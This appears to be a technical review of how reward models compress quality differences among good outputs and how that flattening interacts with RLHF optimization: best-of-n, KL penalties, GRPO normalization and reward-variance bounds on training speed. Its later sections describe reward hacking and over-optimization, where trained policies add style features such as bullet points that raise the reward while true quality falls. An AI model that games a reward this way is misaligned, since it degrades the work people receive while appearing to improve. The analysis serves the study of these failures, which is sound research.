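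The ten agreement rates average 50%, as expected if the two reward models in each contest nearly always preferred opposite responses, since one of them must then be wrong. The rates show which models are better when two disagree, but even a rate of 24.9% is little evidence of how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. Choosing the pairs with the largest disagreements also favors pairs where at least one model scores the two responses far apart, so pairs that every model scores as nearly equal, as compression would produce, are unlikely to appear.

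A reward model can be perfectly calibrated at every level of quality and still compress differences in quality, because calibration compares its predictions with judges' votes, not with quality itself. If judges barely prefer the better of two excellent answers, a model whose rewards reflected the full difference between them would be miscalibrated. Collecting more votes from the same judges only makes the model reproduce that weak preference more exactly.

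### When the judge is an AI

Developers can also get labels from AI judges, which are language models prompted to rate or compare outputs. Replacing human raters with AI judges might solve the problem if it were only that humans discriminate coarsely between outputs.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, studied the sensitivity of seven AI judges. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. With it, they estimated each item's underlying quality from its ratings, once for each AI judge and once for people. They then divided the gap in estimated quality between the top-rated and bottom-rated items for each AI judge by the same gap for people.

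A ratio above 1 means it takes a larger difference in estimated quality to move an item from the lowest rating to the highest with the judge than with human raters. Choi and colleagues call such a judge insensitive. Nearly all the ratios were above 1. For the helpfulness of chatbot answers in HelpSteer2, the ratios ranged from 1.58 to 1.86, and larger models were not consistently closer to people. For the coherence and length of the same answers, several judges had ratios close to 1.

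These figures are weak evidence that AI judges compress quality. The paper describes a ratio above 1 as exaggerating quality differences, which is nearly the opposite of insensitivity. The method also puts each judge's estimates on a scale with roughly the same spread, so the ratio depends on how often a judge uses the ends of the rating scale. Suppose one judge gives the top rating to the best 20% of answers and the bottom rating to the worst 20%, while another reserves each for 2%. If quality follows a bell curve and neither judge makes mistakes, the typical top-rated answer is 1.28 standard deviations above average for the first judge and 2.33 for the second. The ratio is 1.8, even though both judges can see every difference. The measure also covers the whole scale, so it can't show whether sensitivity is lower at the top.

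Two other results bear more directly on high-quality outputs. GEMBA-MQM is an AI judge, and its correlation with experts still fell when only good translations remained. The second result comes from *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used rubrics, or lists of yes-or-no criteria. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied why annotators disagree.) GPT-4.1 wrote a weighted rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model checked which criteria an answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met, and the researchers compared it with GPT-4.1's own choice between pairs of answers.

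The rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure is worse than guessing because the researchers counted ties as wrong, and two good answers can easily meet the same criteria. They then had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of very good answers and add criteria for whatever set them apart. In one medical example, the new criterion was whether the answer said that urgent imaging was needed to confirm a diagnosis. Adding criteria from four such pairs raised agreement by 8.9 points, to 49.2%, on the stronger model's answers and by 2.7 points on the weaker model's.

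No person judged anything in that experiment, so human perception can't have directly caused the drop. The same model wrote the rubrics and made the choices they failed to predict, so it could choose between good answers in ways that its first set of criteria did not capture. Poor discrimination among the best answers therefore occurs even without human judges. AI judges may still have inherited some human insensitivity, since they learn from human writing and often from human preferences.

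### Five explanations and what they predict

The five explanations make different predictions about how reward models score a fixed difference in quality, such as one factual error, between two good outputs and between two poor ones.

| Explanation | Human votes on the same difference | Reward model's score gaps | What would make the reward steeper at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited discrimination | Closer to even among good outputs | Match the votes | Judges who notice more |
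| Few high-quality examples | Equally decisive at every level | Unreliable among good outputs | More comparisons of good outputs |
| Truly closer pairs | Equally decisive at every level | Match the votes | Nothing, since the slope is already right |
| Limited model ability | Equally decisive at every level | Too small among good outputs, even with plenty of data | A more capable model trained on the same votes |
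| Rating ceilings | Decisive when judges compare directly, but both outputs get the top rating | Match the ratings | Direct comparisons, or a scale with more room |

In every study that selects good outputs by their scores or their source, part of the drop almost certainly occurs because the outputs being compared are closer in quality. But COMET and GEMBA-MQM drop by different amounts, which shows that at least some reward models also do worse on good outputs for other reasons.

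The controlled experiment by Bai and colleagues is the best evidence that a scarcity of examples matters. High-quality labels are also scarce when feedback comes from ordinary use. Peng and colleagues found that in a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 17% contained negative feedback and only 1% were explicitly positive, because satisfied users usually move on to the next question. More examples do not always help. *Chasing the Tail* reports that adding 5,000 responses from other models to 5,000 from the policy's own model did not improve how well a Bradley–Terry reward model guided the policy, though it notes that other teams have succeeded with such responses, using up to 20 million samples.

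Scarce data and weak discrimination also make each other worse. A narrow preference takes far more votes to detect than a clear one. If judges split almost evenly over good outputs, a dataset with equal numbers of good and poor pairs still contains much less information about the good ones. Poor human discrimination can therefore partly cause the shortage of information about good outputs.

A reward model shows limited ability when it misses distinctions that another model learns. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model to list the differences between two responses, mark which ones matter, and only then choose. On the easy chat comparisons of RewardBench, an older benchmark, it was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 99.2% for InternLM2-7B-Reward, a conventional reward model. On the harder chat comparisons, which involve subtle differences and distractions,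 it was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the conventional model. Both models were tested against the same labels, so indecisive test labels can't explain the conventional model's extra mistakes, though its training data might. The hard pairs are also subtler than the easy ones, which doesn't mean the responses in them are better.

Rating ceilings affect only reward models that learn from ratings of single outputs, not those that learn from direct comparisons, such as the ones Bai and colleagues collected from crowdworkers. Peng and colleagues sorted users' reactions into four grades, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Their model's reward is the grade it expects, so it can never exceed 4, and as outputs approach that limit, further improvements must add less and less to the reward. Finer scales may help up to a point. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point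 scale with a five-point one, AI judges' ratings of dialogue became more reliable, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

The remaining explanation is inherited discrimination, and there is good evidence for only half of it. Calibrated reward models do reproduce their judges' indifference. For example, Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A reward model that accurately predicts those votes will not penalize a dead link, however capable it is. But crowdworkers may overlook dead links in poor replies just as often as in good ones. Nobody has shown that people find the same difference harder to notice as outputs improve. If they don't, reward models have no extra insensitivity to inherit when scoring good outputs.

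### A test that could decide

Researchers could separate the explanations by planting known numbers of errors in texts. They would take several hundred short texts that editors had checked and list possible errors for each one, such as wrong dates or statements that contradict the rest of the text. They would then make versions of each text with 0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and 17 errors, adding errors from its list in random order. Because the order is random, the first error would be as serious, on average, as the seventeenth. All versions of a text would have the same length and style.

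Judges would compare versions that differ by one error, with the same number of votes at each error level. The log-odds of choosing the cleaner version give the human slope, and the gap between a reward model's scores gives the model slope in the same unit. Suppose judges prefer the version with 16 errors to the one with 17 in 75% of votes, but prefer the flawless version to the one with one error in only 60%. The human slope would fall from 1.1 to 0.4. With 400 independent votes at each level, the standard error of that difference is about 0.15, so the drop would be easy to detect.

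The researchers would train a reward model on the votes, again with equal numbers at each level, and measure its slope on new texts.

| Human slope, from texts with many errors to nearly flawless ones | Model slope | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 0.4 | 1.1 to 0.4 | Inherited discrimination |
| 1.1 to 1.1 | 1.1 to 0.4 | Limited model ability |
| 1.1 to 1.1 | 1.1 to 1.1 | Closer pairs, scarce examples or rating ceilings caused the drops seen elsewhere |
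| 0.4 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 1.1 | None, because the reward is steepest at the top |

Two more reward models would help interpret a result in the third row. The first would learn from the same number of votes, but with very few on nearly flawless texts, as in most real datasets. If its slope fell at the top, a shortage of such examples would be enough to cause the problem. The second would learn from ratings of single texts on a five-point scale, which would reveal a ceiling effect. If neither slope fell, closer pairs would be the most likely remaining explanation.

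A result in the second row also needs a check, because a model might fail to learn from noisy votes even if it could detect the errors. The researchers could replace the human votes with simulated ones that favor the cleaner version 75% of the time at every level. A sufficiently able model would then learn a slope of 1.1 throughout. If the tested model's slope still fell among nearly flawless texts, the limit would lie in the model or its training rather than in the votes.

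Judges who respond to errors may discriminate best between nearly perfect outputs, so planted errors are not the most favorable case for premise 1. The same design would also work for merits, using essays with different numbers of supporting examples.

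## What flattening alone does to optimization

Suppose a reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly, and its only fault is that the reward rises more and more slowly as quality improves. Real reward models also make mistakes, but leaving out those mistakes shows how much of the harm in premise 4, that flatness weakens or misdirects optimization, comes from flatness itself.

### Choosing the best of several outputs

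Flattening does nothing to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can do better at best-of-n than one that ranks perfectly. (Rounding is the one catch, because two scores that round to the same number leave the choice to chance.)

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) derives how best-of-n changes the probability of each output. Let F be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score lower than a given output. When no single output is very likely, best-of-n multiplies that output's probability by about n·F^(n−1). With n = 11, an output that beats 90% of the others becomes 3.8 times as likely, and one that beats half of them becomes about a hundred times less likely. The reward affects these probabilities only through F, which compression leaves unchanged because it preserves the order of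 the outputs.

### How the shape of the reward changes a trained policy

Under KL-penalized training, the size of a reward gap matters because the best policy multiplies the odds between two outputs by exp(gap/β). If every gap shrinks by the same factor, a developer can compensate by lowering β.

Compression at the top, however, shrinks some gaps more than others. The table compares a linear reward with the reward ln q, where q is quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The ln q reward is the curve that Weber's law produces, without its multiplier of 11.5. (With the multiplier, a β 11.5 times as large gives the same policy.) Each reward has its own β, chosen so that both policies move equally far from the reference in the example below.

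| Qualities of the two outputs | Odds multiplied by, with reward ln q and β = 0.1 | Odds multiplied by, with reward q and β = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 1,024 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 and 0.89 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

No single β can make the two columns match. But the logarithmic reward favors very good outputs over good ones almost as strongly as the linear reward does. The two rewards differ greatly only among poor outputs, which a well-trained policy seldom produces.

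Suppose the reference policy's outputs are spread evenly over the scale, so their average quality is 0.5. With the reward ln q and β = 0.1, the best policy has density 11q^10. Its average quality is 11/12, or 0.9167, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln 11 − 10/11, or 1.489. The linear reward reaches the same KL divergence at β = 0.083 with an average quality of 0.9170, so compression lowers average quality by 0.0003 at that divergence.

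No other reward could yield an average quality above 0.9170 at that divergence, because the best policy for the linear reward maximizes average quality minus the KL penalty, and policies with the same divergence have the same penalty. Comparing the two rewards at the same β would be misleading. At β = 0.1, the linear reward yields an average quality of only 0.900, but the policy has moved less, with a KL divergence of 1.303.

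Best-of-11 produces the same density, 11q^10, because F equals q when quality is spread evenly. Amini and colleagues show that best-of-n corresponds to KL-penalized training with log F as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n ignores the size of every gap, so it is equivalent to training on a strongly compressed reward. In worked examples, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) finds that best-of-n comes close to the highest possible win rate against the reference policy for a given KL divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that best-of-n and the best KL-penalized policy reach the same reward as outputs grow very long.

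The loss in quality is larger when optimization is weak, because the policy still produces many poor and middling outputs, for which the logarithmic and linear rewards differ most. With β = 1, the logarithmic reward gives an average quality of 0.667, while a linear reward tuned to the same KL divergence gives 0.676.

The loss is also larger when a few outputs are far better than the rest. Suppose quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that about one output in 150 is more than five times as good as the average. At a KL divergence of 1.489, a linear reward raises average quality to 3.83, while a logarithmic reward raises it to 3.42. The logarithmic reward produces about 15% less improvement because it underweights rare, outstanding outputs.

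Both examples assume that training finds the best policy, that the developer retunes β, that average quality is the right goal, and that the reference policy already produces some excellent outputs. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that KL-penalized training only reweights responses the reference policy can already produce. The best shape of reward changes again if developers plan to apply best-of-n or a similar procedure to the trained policy. *InfAlign* (2024) shows that this shape generally depends on the procedure, the reference policy and the reward model.

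### Steady quality or occasional excellence

A compressed reward also changes how much variation in output quality is optimal. In the example with evenly spread quality, the two policies have almost the same average quality, but the one trained on the logarithmic reward produces an output below 0.5 about once in 2,000 attempts, compared with once in 400 for the other. It also produces slightly fewer outputs above 0.99 (10.5% versus 11.4%).

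Economists call this preference for steady results risk aversion. Its effect is clearest when chance decides how an attempt turns out. Suppose a policy can answer a question from memory, with a quality of 0.5, or search the web, with an equal chance of 0.9 or 0.1 depending on what the search returns. Both options have an average quality of 0.5, so a linear reward gives them the same expected value. Under the logarithmic reward, searching is worth only as much as a guaranteed quality of 0.3, the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of answering from memory by 165.

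The result reverses when the policy controls the outcome. Suppose the choice is instead between a safe opening sentence and an ambitious one, and the quality after the ambitious opening depends on what the policy writes next. Training can then make the good continuation more likely. In the exact solution, training multiplies the odds of the ambitious opening over the safe one by the ratio of their average values of q^10, which is about 180. A compressed reward therefore discourages risks that the policy cannot learn to manage, but not necessarily other risks.

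### Which prompts get the effort

Developers train one policy on thousands of prompts, usually with the same β for all of them. Compression then affects which prompts improve most. Suppose the reference policy has two equally likely outputs for each of two prompts. The outputs have qualities of 0.8 and 0.9 on the easy prompt, and 0.1 and 0.2 on the hard one.

| | Reward ln q, β = 0.1 | Reward q, β = 0.041 |
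|---|---|---|
| Chance of the better output, easy prompt | 76% | 92% |
| Chance of the better output, hard prompt | 99.9% | 92% |
| Quality gained, easy prompt | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Quality gained, hard prompt | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| Average gain | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Average KL divergence | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Both policies move equally far from the reference on average, but with the logarithmic reward, more than four-fifths of the movement is on the hard prompt and the average gain is 9% smaller. That is a loss if every step in quality is worth the same, but a developer who mainly wants to get rid of bad answers might prefer the logarithmic reward.

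Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) flatten the top of the reward on purpose in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They choose a good reference response for each prompt and replace the Bradley–Terry score r with the logarithm of the probability that a judge prefers the scored response to the reference. The new reward rises in step with r well below the reference and is almost flat well above it. Suppose judges prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on the original scores multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10, while training on the new reward multiplies them by about 1.01.

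The reference output has to differ between prompts, because scores for different prompts have no common zero. When Wang and colleagues flattened every prompt's scores around zero, the policy did worse than with the original scores. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt.

They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model for helpfulness and separately for harmlessness. The flattened reward gave higher win rates at every KL divergence. At matched KL divergence, the policy trained on the flattened reward produced fewer very low-scoring and fewer very high-scoring responses, consistent with the examples above.

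These results don't show that flattening would help if the reward had no errors. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to less exploitation of the reward model's mistakes. One of their evaluations also counted a helpful response as a win if it beat the 85th percentile of the starting policy's responses. That measure gives no extra credit for going far beyond the threshold, so it suits a flattened reward.

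### Why training can be slow with a perfect ranking

The exact solution describes the policy that training is aiming for, but not how long training takes to get there. Razin and colleagues show that it can take very long when the rewards for likely outputs are close together. Consider a simple policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each output. Raising the logit for output y changes the average reward at the rate

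π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

where π(y) is the output's probability and r̄ is the policy's average reward. If all the likely outputs have nearly the same reward, the second factor is close to zero for each of them. An outstanding output may score far above the average, but it adds little if the policy almost never produces it. Taken together, these rates form the gradient, whose length can't exceed the standard deviation of the reward.

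For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed to raise average quality by a set amount. The bound is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the standard deviation to a tenth cuts V to a hundredth and makes the bound 4.6 times as high. The bound holds with or without a KL penalty, and it also applies to the time needed to raise the learned reward itself. It is higher for larger improvements, and lower for longer outputs and for networks that are more sensitive to changes in their parameters.

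The theorem assumes bounded rewards, exact gradients, and infinitesimally small training steps. It sets only a minimum training time, so it shows that low reward variance prevents fast training but not that high variance guarantees it. In the other direction, *MMR1* (2025) shows that, for a basic training algorithm, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

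Weber's law would make the reward variance smaller at the top of the quality scale, but not vanishingly small. If the reward is 11.5 ln q, where q is quality on a scale from 0 to 100, outputs spread evenly between 10 and 20 have rewards with a standard deviation of 2.27, compared with 0.39 for outputs spread evenly between 80 and 90. The lower bound on training time would be 3.2 times as high if all the training prompts were like the second case as it would be if they were all like the first. Weber's law would therefore raise the minimum training time by a moderate factor, though the actual slowdown could be larger.

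Much more extreme cases are possible in principle. For a policy with one logit per output, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow. It ranks all the outputs correctly, but its scores fall within a tiny range. They compare it with a reward model that scores one excellent output at 1 and all the others near zero, mostly in the wrong order. Training with the second model is fast as long as the initial policy has a reasonable chance of producing the excellent output.

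They used the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for true quality and trained five reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which left every ranking intact. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using each of the six, and ArmoRM itself, as the reward.

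| Reward model | Reward variance | Ranking accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on pairs from other models | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM, standing in for true quality | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

The shrunken reward model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Even ArmoRM was slower than one of the reward models trained to imitate it during the first couple of epochs (rounds of training). Accuracy mattered more later. With the imitations, true quality leveled off sooner and sometimes fell, and the accurate reward models raised it more for a given KL divergence.

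After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality across the six reward models. That figure comes from only six points, and the correlation was only between 0.26 and 0.41 when the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, different initial training or another stand-in for true quality. Reward variance predicted gains in the learned reward more consistently, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98.

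The low variance in these experiments didn't come from compression at the top. The researchers scaled each reward model to a total variance of about 1, so the figures in the table are roughly the share of variation among answers to the same prompt. About three-quarters of ArmoRM's variation is between prompts, which the policy can't choose. The shrunken model was almost flat on half the prompts at every level of quality, while the KL penalty kept its full strength there. Before rescaling, a reward gap of 1 on those prompts became 0.001, so at the β of 0.05 used in training, even the best possible policy would change the odds by only about 2%. The experiment therefore combines slow training with an optimum close to the starting point.

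In another set of runs, closer to the case of good outputs, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. For a version of Llama-3.2-1B with only basic supervised training, the reward variance was 0.50 to 0.64, and training raised true quality by 0.27 to 0.32. For the version its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, the variance was 0.26 to 0.34, and the gain was 0.10 to 0.12. A reward that flattens at the top would produce this pattern, but so would answers that are closer in quality or a policy with less room to improve.

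*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already found that more accurate reward models don't always produce better policies. The researchers trained small, already dated T5 models to answer factual questions, using reward models saved at different stages of training. The reward models' accuracies ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality and from roughly chance to about 70% for relevance and completeness. Those of moderate accuracy produced the best policies, a result the researchers attributed mainly to overfitting.

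Reward variance at best partly explains their result. The reward models that produced the best policies had higher reward variance than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but lower variance for factuality. The evaluation was also weak, because the models that graded the policies were right only 70% to 78% of the time, hardly more often than the best of the reward models being tested. The later experiments by Razin and colleagues are more informative because they changed the variance while keeping the ranking perfect.

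### Larger steps and rescaled rewards

If gradients are exact, multiplying the reward by a constant or raising the learning rate fixes a reward that is too flat everywhere. For example, multiplying both the reward and β by ten makes the policy follow the same path ten times as fast. In practice, though, training estimates the gradient from a few sampled outputs. Razin and colleagues warn that when the true gradient is tiny, noise may dominate the estimate, and rescaling the reward amplifies that noise too. In their preliminary experiments, neither rescaling the reward nor changing the learning rate noticeably changed the pattern of results, and learning rates that were too high made training unstable.

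A single multiplier is even less useful when rewards are flatter on some prompts than on others. Under Weber's law, the rewards for outputs between 80 and 90 vary about a sixth as much as those for outputs between 10 and 20. Steps six times as large would restore the speed of optimization on prompts with outputs in the higher range, but would be six times too large for prompts with outputs in the lower range.

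Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that Adam, the usual training algorithm, does not solve this problem. Adam adjusts the size of each step for a whole batch of prompts, so prompts with little variation in reward still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. In three of the seven datasets they examined, for many prompts, the starting model's outputs all received nearly the same low reward. Higher learning rates and two ways of making outputs more varied were not enough to fix this. A short phase of training on good example answers helped, and on some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with examples for all of them.

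On those prompts, the reward was flat at the bottom of the quality range, where an example answer can easily be much better than anything the model writes. Better examples are harder to find when the model's outputs are excellent. Developers can instead divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which evens out the pace of learning across prompts but enlarges any errors in the reward along with the real differences.

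## What flattening does when the reward also contains error

A reward model learns whatever predicts the votes, including preferences that have little to do with quality. If judges slightly favor answers with bullet points, the reward model will score bullet points highly even where they add nothing. Suppose the reward is the logarithm that Weber's law produces for quality, plus a steady payment for style:

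r = 11.5 ln q + 0.3s

Here q is quality on a scale from 0 to 100, and s counts units of style, such as bullet points. Suppose also that one unit of effort raises either q or s by one unit. The limit on effort in training is how far the policy can move before the KL penalty outweighs the extra reward.

At quality q, another unit of quality adds about 11.5/q to the reward, while another bullet point always adds 0.3. At a quality of 10, a unit of quality adds almost four times as much as a bullet point. The two add the same amount at a quality of about 38, and at 80 a unit of quality adds only about half as much as a bullet point. A policy that starts at a quality of 20 with 40 units of effort gets the highest reward by putting 18 into quality and 22 into bullet points. If it had another 40 units, it would get the highest reward by putting all of them into bullet points.

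In this example quality stops improving, but it can fall if adding style lowers it. Suppose each bullet point breaks up the argument and lowers quality by half a unit. Adding one then raises the reward whenever quality is above 19, so a policy that writes outputs of quality 80 gains reward by adding bullet points until quality has dropped to 19. If each unit of quality always added 0.7 to the reward, the same policy would add no bullet points.

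The example assumes that the reward for adding style stays constant while the reward for improving quality shrinks. If judges also notice the tenth bullet point less than the first, the reward for style shrinks too, and the policy stops adding bullet points sooner. The example also assumes that judges respond to merits. If they respond to errors instead, with the constant of 5 used earlier, improving quality raises the reward more than adding style does when quality is above about 67, and less when it is below. The incentive to add style is therefore strongest in poor outputs.

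Style may also be cheaper to produce than quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that this is why training so often increases length, deference and formatting. (Their "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" uses "compression" in another sense, for the squeezing of many different values into one score.)

### Over-optimization

A policy that keeps adding bullet points as its quality falls is an example of over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure over-optimization carefully. Human votes were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of true quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimized a policy against the smaller models and tracked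 its gold score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, it followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constant a describes the early improvement, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the curve's form using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty made training stop earlier but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

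The gold model always labeled the output it scored higher as the better one, however small the difference. The judge therefore had perfect discrimination at every level of quality, yet over-optimization still happened. This shows that over-optimization can happen without coarse human perception, though coarse perception may make it worse.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what happens when the learned reward is true quality plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves, selecting for a high reward selects for quality and error in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, half of any gain in reward is a gain in true quality. Under this model, true quality always rises with the reward, though more slowly, so independent error of this kind cannot explain the fall in quality. Very high rewards must be linked to worse outputs in some other way, for example through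 bullet points that raise the reward but break up an argument.

The same curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on votes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve predicts win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization.

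How far a policy can safely move depends on how many votes the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model where the qualities of possible responses follow a bell curve, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. If comparisons are the limiting factor, doubling the gain means raising their number to the fourth power, from 1,000 to a trillion. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Noisy votes can reduce the gain by a constant factor, but they leave the form of the law unchanged. The noise in the proof has the same size at every level of quality, though, so the result doesn't cover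 judges who become less precise as outputs improve.

### Dividing rewards by their spread

Flattening shrinks the reward gaps between good outputs, which should at least keep training from strongly favoring one over another. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, removes this protection by rescaling the rewards. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of outputs, often eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The resulting number, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the output's probability.

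Suppose quality contributes a spread of 1.0 to the rewards in one group and 0.1 in another, and error contributes 0.2 in both.

| | Quality spread 1.0 | Quality spread 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the rewards | 1.02 | 0.22 |
| Spread of the advantages | 1 | 1 |
| Quality's share of the variance | 96% | 20% |
| Part of the advantage's spread due to quality | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Part of the advantage's spread due to error | 0.20 | 0.89 |
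| Better output of a random pair scores higher | 94% | 65% |

The updates are as large in the second group as in the first, but they mostly reflect error. The harm depends on the kind of error. Errors that vary at random from output to output push the policy in different directions and largely cancel over thousands of prompts. If the error always favors the same feature, the updates keep pushing the policy in the same direction, and it learns to produce that feature.

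Weber's law alone would usually cause a milder drop. In the earlier example, the spread due to quality was 2.27 for outputs between 10 and 20 and 0.39 for those between 80 and 90. If error adds a spread of 0.2, quality's share of the variance falls from 99% to 79%. If error adds 0.5, it falls from 95% to 38%. The calculation is the same when rewards are close together because the outputs really are alike, and GRPO treats both cases the same way.

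The clearest reports of this failure come from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a model that generates images from text, using a version of GRPO and several reward models that score one image at a time. The scores for images of the same prompt were tightly clustered. During training, the rewards kept rising while the images got worse. The reward model HPSv2 led to oversaturated colors, and UnifiedReward led to unnaturally dark images. The researchers attribute this to an "illusory advantage", which arises because each update is scaled by 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores.

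Their remedy is to have a model compare every pair of images in the group and use each image's win rate as its reward. On their own benchmark, which checks whether images match their prompts, the original model scored 61.3. Training with HPSv2 lowered this to 58.8, training with UnifiedReward raised it to 63.6, and training on win rates raised it to 69.5. After training with HPSv2, all four automatic measures of image quality rose, including three not used in the training, so they would not have revealed the drop.

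The improvement doesn't show that dividing by σ was the main fault, because *Pref-GRPO* also divides the win rates by their standard deviation. If eight images were equally good and the comparisons were random, some images would still win more often than others, and the algorithm would scale those differences to the same spread as real ones. The method works only if the comparisons are more reliable than single scores. Its comparisons also came from a different model, a version of UnifiedReward that reasons before it chooses, so part of the gain may come from using a better model.

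Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, examine the division by the standard deviation. In their example, four images score 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and four others score 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. The gaps in the first group are ten times as large, yet both groups have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. They prove that the expected advantage contains a factor of one over the standard deviation, which makes it a biased estimate of the true advantage and exaggerates it where scores are close.

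They therefore divide by the spread of the whole batch rather than each prompt's spread. They also raise the size of each output's lead over the group average to a power greater than one, which gives large leads more weight and small ones less. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, FLUX.1-dev's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 with ordinary GRPO training and rose to 0.67 with the new method. On a second benchmark with long prompts, the untrained model scored 69.2, ordinary GRPO 65.7 and the new method 68.3, so the new method reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

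This remedy would flatten a compressed reward further. If the algorithm squares each lead, the spread among outputs between 80 and 90 drops from about a sixth to about a thirty-fourth of the spread among those between 10 and 20. Dividing by each prompt's spread lets error influence which good outputs the policy favors, while shrinking the small gaps keeps the policy from learning much about the differences among good outputs.

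### Misranking at the top

If a reward contains error, how much it matters depends on where in the range of quality the error occurs. Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about this in *Chasing the Tail*. They measure true quality so that the reference policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes average quality the same as the win rate against the reference policy. A function f turns true quality into the learned reward. If the learned rewards are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the best policy depends only on the penalty β, and its average quality is

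∫ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / ( β(exp(1/β) − 1) )

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of outputs with reward u. The exponential gives the highest rewards by far the most weight. At β = 0.1, outputs with a reward of 1 count 2.7 times as much as those with 0.9 and 22,000 times as much as those with 0.

The formula gives the following win rates when the reward model puts some of the outputs in exactly the wrong order.

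| KL divergence | All ranked correctly | Top 10% reversed | Top half reversed | Bottom 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 81% | 80% | 63% | 49% |
| 1.30 | 90% | 89% | 60% | 64% |
| 2.91 | 98% | 92% | 52% | 97% |
| 4.30 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 50.5% | 99.5% |

If the reward ranks the top half of outputs in reverse order, the win rate rises a little above 50% and then falls back, much as in over-optimization. If it reverses the bottom 90% instead, a policy that stays close to the reference policy does no better than the reference, but one that moves far enough away does almost as well as with a perfect reward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from the reward being inaccurate for high-reward outputs. They also find that ranking the top 40% correctly is enough for a win rate close to the best possible.

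Their theorem covers only misranking, because it assumes that the learned reward has the same distribution as the true one. A function that preserves the order of outputs and keeps them evenly spread between 0 and 1 can't change any of their values, so this assumption rules out compression. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that compression at the top is harmful. In the earlier example with evenly spread quality, the loss was negligible when a compressed reward ranked everything correctly.

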